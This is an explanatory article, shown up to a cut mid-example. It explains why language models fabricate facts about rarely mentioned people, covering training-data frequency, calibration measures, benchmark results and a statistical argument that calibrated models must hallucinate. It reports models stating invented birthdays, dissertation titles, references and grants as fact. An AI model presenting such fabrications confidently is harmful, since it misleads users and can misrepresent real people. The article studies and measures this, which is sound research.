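# Why language models invent facts about little-known people, and what reduces it

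## What happens when a model is asked about someone it has barely read about?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, produce text one word at a time, using patterns from an enormous body of writing. They answer questions about famous people fairly well, but when asked about people who rarely appear in that writing, they often give specific details that are false, such as a birthday, an employer or the title of a thesis. Researchers usually call such a detail a hallucination. A plainer word is fabrication, meaning a specific false statement that a model presents as fact without support.

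In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked models about Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which dates from 2001. GPT-4o, through ChatGPT, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek's R1 model gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. None of the three models searched the web, so the answers came from parametric knowledge, meaning what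 a model can produce from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The problem also affects questions that aren't about people, and models newer than those of early 2025. In November 2025, the same group asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). All of these models are now more than a year old, and the group also notes that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

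### How a fact gets into a model

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, which is an exercise in next-word prediction. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the word that did follow would have received slightly more. (The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Developers run this over trillions of words. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps, where the bar means "given":

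p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the first Kalai paper, illustrates the problem with photographs of pets. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs because they look different, but it cannot learn to identify a pet's birthday from a photograph because there is no pattern to find. Similarly, a model can easily learn that a date follows "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" from text about other people's births, but it can learn the correct date only from text about Kalai.

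Models also learn the general pattern before they learn facts about individuals, so a model can write a plausible birthplace well before it can write the correct one. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, birthplace and employer. Early in training, the models learned which values occur and how often. Their performance then stalled at exactly the best level possible without knowing anything about any individual. They began to attach the right city to the right name only after this plateau, which lasted longer when there were more people to learn.

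A model retains a fact better when the fact recurs in its training text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it assigned to the facts in it jumped. The gain then faded, quickly at first and more slowly later, until the passage appeared again. These gains build up when a fact recurs often, but after a very long gap the model may have to learn the fact again almost from scratch. The researchers suggest this as a plausible reason why models do badly on rare knowledge.

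Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text, with each person appearing between one and 256 times. Models trained on this text rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose between about 10 and 100 appearances. These were tiny models trained on a billion tokens, so the thresholds may not carry over to commercial systems. The design does show why training neglects rare cases. The nine groups of people were equal in size, but the group that appeared 256 times supplied about half of all the biographies, while the group that appeared once supplied one in 511. Training lowers the average error over all text, and learning about the second group reduces that average very little. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), a fact's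 expected contribution to the changes in a model's weights is proportional to how often the fact occurs.

How often a fact appears in training text only partly determines whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to training text, found that models forgot some facts that occurred more than a thousand times and learned some that occurred ten times or fewer. When a fact appears in training and how the text refers to the person may also matter.

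### The long tail, and how to measure a person's place in it

Writers mention a few people constantly and most people hardly at all. Statisticians call the second group the long tail. Simkin and Roychowdhury measured this pattern in *Theory of Aces*, using Google results from 2003 for the 392 German fighter aces of the First World War. Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", accounted for 27% of all the web pages that mentioned any of them. The 60 pilots with the fewest victories shared 2.6%, or about eight pages each. The number of pilots mentioned on F pages was roughly proportional to F to the power −1.9, so pilots with ten times the mentions were about eighty times rarer.

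Even those 60 were on a list of aces, but most people have no comparable record. English Wikipedia had about 2.1 million biographies of living and dead people in March 2026, according to WikiProject Women in Red, while more than eight billion people are alive.

The natural measure of how much a model has read about someone is entity frequency, which is how often the person appears in the model's pretraining text. Measuring it requires access to that text, which most companies keep closed. It also requires care with names, since a count of "John Smith" includes everyone called John Smith. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, measured entity frequency across 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's pretraining data, after using another model to remove nicknames and short forms that could refer to somebody else.

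When a model's training text isn't public, researchers use a person's popularity to estimate how much the model has read about them. They usually measure popularity by Wikipedia page views and the number of language editions that cover the person. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, combines page views with measures such as the length of the entity's page and the number of references behind its recorded facts. For academic papers, *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) used citation counts and found that models invented authors more often for little-cited work.

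Mozafari and colleagues tested page views as a proxy by comparing them with true mention counts for 400 people, the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned in their sample. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.82 overall but 0.003 among the 200 least mentioned. Some of that drop is expected, because correlations tend to be weaker within a narrow range of counts, and sampling only the two extremes inflates the overall figure. Still, it is fairly clear that page views can separate the famous from the obscure but are close to useless for ranking obscure people against each other.

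Studies that did not pick extremes found weaker agreement. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reported a correlation of about 0.34 between page views and frequency in a sample of Wikipedia text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.29 between counts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, and counts in a real pretraining corpus.

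The people researchers call "long-tail" can still be fairly well documented. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), for instance, classes an entity as long-tail if its Wikipedia page draws fewer than 1,000 views a month, and as popular if it draws more than 100,000. Someone whose page gets 900 views a month is obscure by that standard but far better documented than nearly everyone alive. Results on such people probably understate the problem for people who are even less known.

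### Three things called confidence

People say that a chatbot was "confident" about a wrong birthday, and they may mean any of three things.

Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the answer's probability is their product, 0.36. Longer answers tend to get lower products simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which here gives 0.71. Users normally don't see answer probabilities.

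Stated confidence is the model's answer when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%". The model generates this answer like any other text, and it can carry almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small chat models (three to nine billion parameters) that reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong.

The model's answer also sounds assured, without "I think" or "possibly". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that expressions of certainty in model output partly imitate how people write in the training text. Encyclopedias and obituaries state birth dates without hedging, so a model that has learned their style will do the same.

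In the Kalai birthday example, the model sounded much more certain than it seems to have been. It gave a bare date with no qualification, though the prompt had asked for that format. Three attempts gave three different dates, which suggests that the model had spread its probability over many dates, although three attempts are few. Nobody asked the model for a percentage, so its stated confidence is unknown.

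*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's answer probabilities and its stated confidence are not interchangeable measures, since either can be reliable when the other is not. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about which is better, and shows that the result can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

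"Reliable" here means well calibrated, which is when confidence matches accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Likewise, a model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

The common summary figure is expected calibration error. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

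ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. Take ten answers. The model holds five of them at 90%, and three of those are right, so accuracy is 60% and the gap is 30 points. It holds the other five at 50%, and two are right, a gap of 10 points. The expected calibration error is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.20. One more correct answer among the 90% group would halve it, which is a good reason to distrust the figure on small samples.

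Expected calibration error can also hide poor calibration on obscure people when a model is well calibrated on average. Suppose a model answers ten questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets seven right. Its expected calibration error is zero. But suppose it got all five questions about celebrities right and only two of the five about obscure people. Then it was underconfident by 30 percentage points on the celebrities and overconfident by the same amount on the obscure people.

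### Four situations

"Someone the model knows little about" covers a range of cases with important differences. Well-known people are at one end, since the training text repeats their basic facts many times. Kalai and colleagues observe, for example, that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

Next comes the person whose name is familiar but whose facts are not. The online magazine Sify, in an account of research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a researcher asking Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent computer scientist. Claude answered with the title of a famous paper on image recognition, which other people wrote. Entity frequency can mislead badly in such cases, because it counts mentions of the person and not of the fact in question. A name may appear ten thousand times and the person's birthday once, in a single document. (Facts that appear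 exactly once have a theorem of their own, which links their share of the training text to the rate of fabrication.)

A real person may also be absent from the training data altogether, as most private individuals are. A correct answer exists, perhaps in a document somewhere, but the model could not have learned it. The sparsely documented are these people and those about whom the training data contains only a little.

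Finally, the name may be invented, like the fictional "Michael Batkin" used by Anthropic's researchers. Invented names are convenient for experiments because there is no correct birthday to give, so any specific answer is a fabrication. To a model, an invented person can be indistinguishable from a real one who is absent from its training data, but only the real person can be looked up, or harmed by a false answer. The training experiments of Zucchet and colleagues and of Lu and Zhang also used invented people, but they appeared in the training data a controlled number of times.

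Kalai is most likely a similar case to Karpathy. All three made-up dissertations were about machine learning or algorithms, which is the right field, so the models had evidently learned something about the name. Outsiders can't check how often, if ever, Kalai's birthday appeared in DeepSeek-V3's training text, because that text isn't public.

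## How much does error depend on how often a person appears in the training text?

Some developers publish their training text, and researchers have used it to compare how often a fact appears with how often models get it right. Models make far more errors about rarely mentioned people and things, and the rarity itself is at least part of the cause. The effect looks stronger when researchers count how often the particular fact appears rather than how often the person's name does.

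### Counting documents, then deleting them

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made one of the first large counts of the documents relevant to a question. They ran an entity linker, software that works out which person, place or thing a name refers to, over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training corpora of two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM. For questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For example, a document is relevant to the question of which city Dante was born in if it mentions both Dante and Florence.

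Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in the training text. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters (weights), got 25% of TriviaQA questions right when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The prompt showed four questions with their answers before the new question, which encourages the model to answer rather than refuse, so low accuracy in this experiment mostly means wrong answers.

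Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. When people answered the Natural Questions with the relevant text in front of them, they did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the models' pattern.

The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. So of ten documents counted as relevant, perhaps three or four state the fact.

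So far this is a correlation, and rare facts could differ from common ones in some other way that affects accuracy. To test for a cause, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, an open web corpus. They grouped questions by their number of relevant documents and picked 100 from each group. Then they deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained the model again from scratch. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, the first model had already done badly, and the second did about the same.

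This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, with two limits. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse at everything. The experiment also compared only all of the documents with none, so it can't show how accuracy rises with each added document. Lu and Zhang's experiment with invented biographies varied the number of appearances, but in tiny models. The rest of the evidence on real subjects is correlational.

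The paper's most useful result for questions about people may be a side experiment, which tested whether the number of documents that mention the subject at all predicts accuracy. It did over all questions, but not among those whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. The count had worked overall only because famous subjects tend to appear alongside more of everything, including the right answers. If someone's birthday is in three documents, it makes little difference whether their name is in fifty others or fifty thousand. Karpathy's familiar name and unfamiliar papers fit this pattern. *KGHaluBench* uses a similar idea to estimate difficulty, giving a weight to each kind of fact as well as each subject. An album's artist, for instance, is usually better documented than its record label.

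Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more training text would fix the problem. They compared the document counts for the TriviaQA questions across five corpora, collected by different groups in different ways. The rank correlations ran from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is obscure in one corpus is nearly always obscure in the others, and pooling them would add little. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, found that training on more text reduced false statements only marginally, although adding specialised text, such as scientific papers, helped a great deal within its own field. They also found more false statements about things that appear less often in training text.

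Larger models did better. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of its size, but slowly. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, which is several million times more than any model in the study had, though the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵. Neither figure is a forecast, because the estimate extends the trend far beyond the data and assumes that developers change only the model's size.

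### Less popular subjects and whole biographies

Standard question sets lean towards well-known subjects, so Mallen, Asai and colleagues built PopQA for *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). It contains 14,000 questions about subjects that range widely in popularity, including films, books and places as well as people. They drew facts at random from Wikidata and used templates to turn them into questions. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relationship such as "occupation" or "director". They measured the subject's popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views.

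The best of the ten models they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% and one with 20 billion got 16%. The gains from extra size were almost entirely on popular subjects. This is slightly at odds with the steady gains that Kandpal and colleagues found on rare questions, but the two groups define "rare" differently. They agree that models of that period were far from closing the gap.

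Popularity only modestly predicts whether a model will answer a given question correctly. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for one of the smallest models, which had presumably learned too few facts for popularity to matter much.

Popularity also mattered less for some kinds of question. Models did well on "country" and "sport", for example, whether or not the subject was popular. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to guessing, because a model can often infer nationality from a name, and when there are few possible answers it can pick the most common one. So a correct answer about an obscure person isn't always evidence of knowledge, though a model can't guess a birthday from a surname the way it can guess a nationality.

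People rarely ask a chatbot for one fact from a template. They ask who somebody is. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, studied this case by asking models to "Tell me a bio of" 183 people. They sampled the people evenly across five levels of rarity and four regions of the world. Human annotators then broke each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, and other annotators checked those against English Wikipedia. A biography's score is a simple share:

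score = (atomic facts that Wikipedia supports) / (all atomic facts in the biography)

A model's FActScore is the average percentage of supported facts in the biographies it writes, excluding any it declines to write. In one example, a model wrote a sentence about the television appearances of the performer Ylona Garcia. Of the sentence's eight atomic facts, four were supported by Wikipedia, two were unsupported, and two were irrelevant because they elaborated on the unsupported ones, so the sentence scored 50%.

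The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58% overall, and its score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer. A typical ChatGPT biography contained about 35 atomic facts, so at 16% about 29 of them would have lacked support. InstructGPT, an older model, scored 42% overall. PerplexityAI, which searches the web, scored 71%, and its score also dropped for rarer people. These are the most direct measurements of the effect on people.

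Some of that drop may come from checking the statements against Wikipedia, which has less information about obscure people. A true statement counts as unsupported if Wikipedia omits it. Min and colleagues raise this possibility. ChatGPT also declined to answer about 14% of the time, and the score excludes those cases. Each level of rarity contained only about 37 people.

Another flaw in FActScore inflates the models' scores. It checks each fact separately, so, as *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) points out, it can't tell apart people who share a name. A biography that combines the careers of two men called Dick Hanley can score 100%, since every statement in it is true of one of them. Models are especially likely to make this kind of error about private individuals with common names.

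All 183 people had Wikipedia pages, including those Min and colleagues called "very rare" because their page views and their mentions in Wikipedia were both below 100.

Every model was also less accurate in the later parts of a biography than at the beginning. Biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which other texts repeat most often, and then move on to details that fewer texts mention. This fits the finding that the frequency of the fact matters, and not only that of the person. A model can also build on an early mistake, which leads to more errors later in the biography.

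### A formula for recall

The studies so far consider model size and frequency separately. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combines them in one equation. It is the most complete attempt to measure how much frequency matters, but it tested scholarly references rather than facts about people, so its numbers don't apply directly to people.

Researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from very broad ones, such as energy, to very narrow ones, such as preventing school dropout in rural areas. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify searched scholarly databases for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the closest real record. It scored each reference from 0 to 1, adding points for fields that matched the record and subtracting points for fields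 that contradicted it. The researchers multiplied this by a topic-relevance score, so a real paper about something else received zero. They call the product recall quality.

One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify. The other four checked the service without counting that person's ratings. In 301 human ratings, it never passed an invented reference as real, and its only mistakes were failing to confirm 17 real papers.

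The main analysis used 16 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. All 16 are dense, meaning that they use all of their parameters for every token. The researchers fitted this equation:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, the unit that fits the published coefficients. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature, and is a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

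Take a model with 70 billion parameters and the topic of voter turnout, which has 10,283 works. The logarithm of 70 is 1.845 and the logarithm of 10,283 is 4.012. The sum inside the brackets is 1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 4.012 − 5.19 = −0.61, and σ(−0.61) is 0.35. The same calculation for two other topics in political science and two other sizes of model gives these predictions:

| Topic (works in OpenAlex) | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
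|---|---|---|---|
| Political science (285,942) | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Voter turnout (10,283) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Biometric voter registration (171) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

The 405-billion-parameter model does about as well on the narrowest topic as the 70-billion-parameter model does on a topic between the other two. By the equation, making a model ten times larger helps as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by about 1,600. This doesn't mean that frequency matters little, because the number of works on a topic only loosely tracks how often any one paper appears in training text. A larger literature mostly contains more papers rather than more mentions of the same ones.

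Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality, and adding topic frequency raises that to 60%. Some of the remaining 40% comes from differences in training. Two models of the same size could differ by as much as 0.23 in quality. Smith and colleagues also report that size explains 74% to 94% of the variation within a single model family, but each of those fits uses only three to six models, and a line through three points often fits well. The standard errors treat all 384 combinations of model and topic as independent, which they aren't, and Smith and colleagues say the true uncertainty is wider.

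Of the 38 models, 37 showed a positive correlation between the size of a topic's literature and recall quality, with a median of 0.55. The exception was Grok 3, at about zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best performer, was also close to zero because it did well on most topics, but it still scored 0.90 on climate change (1.2 million works) and only 0.43 on school dropout in rural areas (32 works). A model can therefore show almost no overall correlation with frequency and still recall sparsely documented subjects poorly.

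Based on the published coefficients, a model would need about 33 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on that last topic, roughly twenty times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper's own figure is 50 trillion. In either case, increasing size alone looks like an expensive way to improve accuracy on obscure facts.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the curve is S-shaped because facts interfere with one another. A network has to store far more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts overlap. Repetition in training strengthens a fact's signal, a larger network reduces the interference, and a model recalls the fact when its signal is strong enough relative to the interference. Their data fit this explanation, but they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same shape. They also couldn't vary frequency themselves, so the study can't establish a cause.

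The wrong references show what models produce when they have little to recall. Asked about political science, Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. As the Llama models got larger, completely invented references became less common, but many references were real papers with a wrong detail. SourceVerify could fully verify 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and could not verify 42% at all. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the figures were 72% and 13%.

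The small models correctly recalled only very famous papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. A paper's citation count is probably the study's closest parallel to how often a person is mentioned in the training text.

Models may make more errors on questions about people than the equation suggests, because a question like the one about Kalai's birthday has only one right answer. A model asked for ten papers on climate change, by contrast, can list the ten it is most likely to get right, out of more than a million.

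### Poor proxies and contrary results

Most of these studies use a stand-in for frequency, so it matters that Wikidata matches real pretraining text only weakly. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* compared the number of Wikidata facts that involve an entity with the number of times its names appear in Dolma, the 11-terabyte corpus used to train the OLMo models. The correlation was 0.29 for the counts and 0.255 for the ranks.

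Some of the mismatch between Wikidata and the Dolma count arises because the count didn't separate people who share a name. Even so, a study that picks its obscure people by how little Wikidata records about them will include many whom the training text mentions often. Such misclassification usually makes an effect look smaller, because it puts well-documented people in the obscure group and obscure people in the well-documented group. Error may therefore depend more strongly on frequency than the studies with weak proxies suggest. Counts from another large text corpus look much more reliable, given how closely the five corpora in the Kandpal study agreed. However, that comparison left out questions with no relevant documents, so it provides little evidence about people whom the corpora barely mention.

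The Dolma study also found that whether a model recognises a fact can depend on which person the question names first. The researchers asked OLMo2-32B about married couples in which one partner's name appeared more than 100,000 times in the corpus and the other's fewer than 1,000 times. The model recognised 71% of the marriages when the famous partner came first ("Is A married to B?", where A is the famous partner), but only 45% when the obscure partner did. When both partners were famous, the order made no significant difference.

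All the marriages were real, and one "yes" in up to 36 wordings counted as recognition, so both percentages overstate how well the model recognizes the marriages. But lenient scoring does not easily explain the gap between them, since the couples were the same in both cases. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* suggests that writers usually put the famous person first, so the model has mostly seen the fact in that order. A question about an obscure person naturally starts with that person's name, which is the order the model handles worse.

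Some results seem to contradict this pattern. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives every medical concept an identification number. The models received hospital discharge notes with the medical terms marked and had to supply the number for each term. Between 14% and 19% of the numbers they gave don't exist in the current US edition. The correlation between how common a concept is and how often the models invented a number for it was −0.04, which is statistically significant but explains less than 0.2% of the variation.

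The study measured frequency in 100,000 other discharge notes, though, not in training text. The terms that most often led to invented numbers were common blood-test abbreviations such as "MCV", which doctors write all the time without the catalogue number next to them. As with the birthday that appears in three documents, the frequency of the subject helps little if the training text seldom contains the subject and the answer together. The researchers did find slightly more inventions for more specific concepts (a correlation of 0.09), which they think are rarer in training text.

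The measure also leaves out most of the mistakes, because it counts only numbers that don't exist, not real numbers given for the wrong concept. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a nonexistent number for 14% of the terms and the correct one for 45%, which leaves about 41% with a real but wrong number. The medical result doesn't show whether those errors depend on frequency, so it is more a warning against counting only invented numbers than a counterexample.

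Another contrary result concerns facts that a model does know. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, looked for facts that Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter chat version) got right with one wording of a question and wrong with another. They sorted about 200 of the wrong answers into wrong names, expressions of uncertainty, and irrelevant answers. The mix hardly changed with the subject's popularity. There were 28 wrong names for subjects with fewer than 10,000 page views in the past year, and 28 for subjects with more than a million.

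This means that the model makes similar kinds of errors about obscure and famous subjects, but not necessarily equally often. The table covers about fifty errors from each band of popularity, so it can't show which band had more. In a separate analysis, the researchers found a weak tendency for less-viewed facts to produce more errors. They also deliberately excluded every fact that the model never got right, and rarity should have its largest effect on those facts. Their result does show that frequency isn't the only source of error, since a model can have learned a fact and still miss it because of how someone phrased the question.

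### How newer models do on people

The models in the founding studies date from 2023 or earlier. A more recent test covers just one person. In *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the incorrect facts in each answer. The report's summary gives the number of models as 29, but its results table lists 33. The queries ran from April 2025 to February 2026 through the companies' programming interfaces, not their chat websites.

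Thirteen of the models made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro four, Grok 4 nine, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, at least ten. Like the errors about Kalai's dissertation, these were plausible and in the right field. Monperrus received a doctorate from the University of Rennes 1 in 2008, but models gave the location as Bordeaux or Lille and the year as 2007 or 2009. Three models said Monperrus had received a European Research Council grant that never existed.

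The design is attractive because only the subject could check such answers completely. But the ranking is fragile, because each model answered only once and the error count ignores how much it wrote. The shortest biography, by GPT-5 nano, had no errors, while the longest, at about eight times the length, had the most. A model can avoid errors by knowing the facts or by saying very little. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised figure by that name, which Monperrus accepts as true but regards as a different kind of failure.

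The test seems less representative of questions about average individuals than the report suggests. An academic with publications and well-known software has a much longer written record than most people, and many of the models had clearly learned a good deal about this one. Because the test covers only one person, it also can't show how errors change with frequency. It does show that by 2025 several models could describe a moderately documented person without a false statement, while others released at about the same time could not.

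For late 2026, the best figures are on general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. It isn't a test about people, but it separates what a model knows from what it does when it doesn't know. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate takes only the questions that it didn't get right and asks how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partial one:

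hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

A net score from −100 to 100 rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. It is zero when there are as many correct answers as wrong ones.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. A related model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. (The October 2026 version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are mostly lower than those from the earlier version.)

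If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits its description, these figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon would have got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or half-answered the rest. So Fable 5.1 knew more but also gave over four times as many wrong answers. Frequency in the training text explains much about which facts a model lacks, but two models with similar gaps can differ greatly in how often they invent answers.

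## Why does learning from text lead to invented facts about people mentioned once?

Rarity in the training text explains why a model doesn't know someone's birthday, but not why it gives a date anyway. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) argued on statistical grounds that a model that predicts text well will state false facts of certain kinds, at a rate that can be estimated from the training text. Kalai and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to cover questions and the option of answering "I don't know".

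The 2024 paper uses the example of a woman called Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write sentences like this. But if the same software writes such sentences on its own, one likely word after another, nearly all of them will be false. Pretraining likewise rewards a language model for predicting text, but people then use the model to write.

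### Judging statements and producing them

Proving that a model must make errors is hard because some models make none. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything is never wrong, and neither is one that only repeats true sentences from its training text. To address this, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

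Imagine a long list of statements. Half come from ordinary text, which the argument assumes to be free of errors. The other half are false statements picked at random, such as wrong birthdays. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It accepts a statement if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. (A model that spread its probability evenly over all the false statements would give each one exactly 1/|E|.)

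Used this way, the model can make two kinds of mistake. One is to accept a false statement. The false statements share half the list equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model generates an accepted false statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the statement's share of the list.

The other mistake is to reject a true statement. Suppose the true statements that the model rejects make up 20% of ordinary text, and therefore 10% of the list. A well-trained model generates statements below the threshold about as often as they occur in ordinary text, so about 20% of its output will be such statements. Nearly all of them will be false, because there are few true statements compared with false ones and the model gives each statement below the threshold a tiny probability. The rate of false output is therefore again about twice the 10% misclassification rate.

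Theorem 1 combines the two cases:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of the list that it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of false ones, and bars around a set mean the number of statements in it. If T is the set of statements that the model accepts, δ is the absolute difference between the share of the model's output that falls in T and the share of ordinary text that does.

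The theorem holds for any model, but it implies a high error rate only if the last two terms are small. The first is small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The second, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to shrink it. If a model generated the accepted statements less often than they occur in text, raising all their probabilities slightly and lowering the rest would improve its predictions. Training keeps making such improvements until none are left, at which point δ is zero.

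### Estimating how many people are missing

If the training text never gives a person's birthday, no classifier can do better than chance on it. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues prove this by treating the date as if it were picked at random after training, which they can do because training can't depend on a date that the text doesn't contain. Suppose people whose birthdays are missing from the training text account for 20% of the birthday statements in ordinary text. They then account for 20% of the list, and the classifier gets half of those wrong, or 10% of the list. Doubling that gives an error rate of about 20%.

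The remaining problem is to estimate how much of ordinary text concerns people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. The training text itself is enough to make this estimate, using a method that Alan Turing devised for samples of any kind and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next item will be new as the share of the sample made up of items that have appeared exactly once.

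Suppose a corpus has ten sentences that each state a birthday. Five are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and two come from obituaries of private individuals, Edna Marsh and Piotr Lis (both invented for this example). Two of the ten sentences state singleton facts, so the singleton rate is 20%. The rate is a share of sentences. As a share of the four people, it would be 50%.

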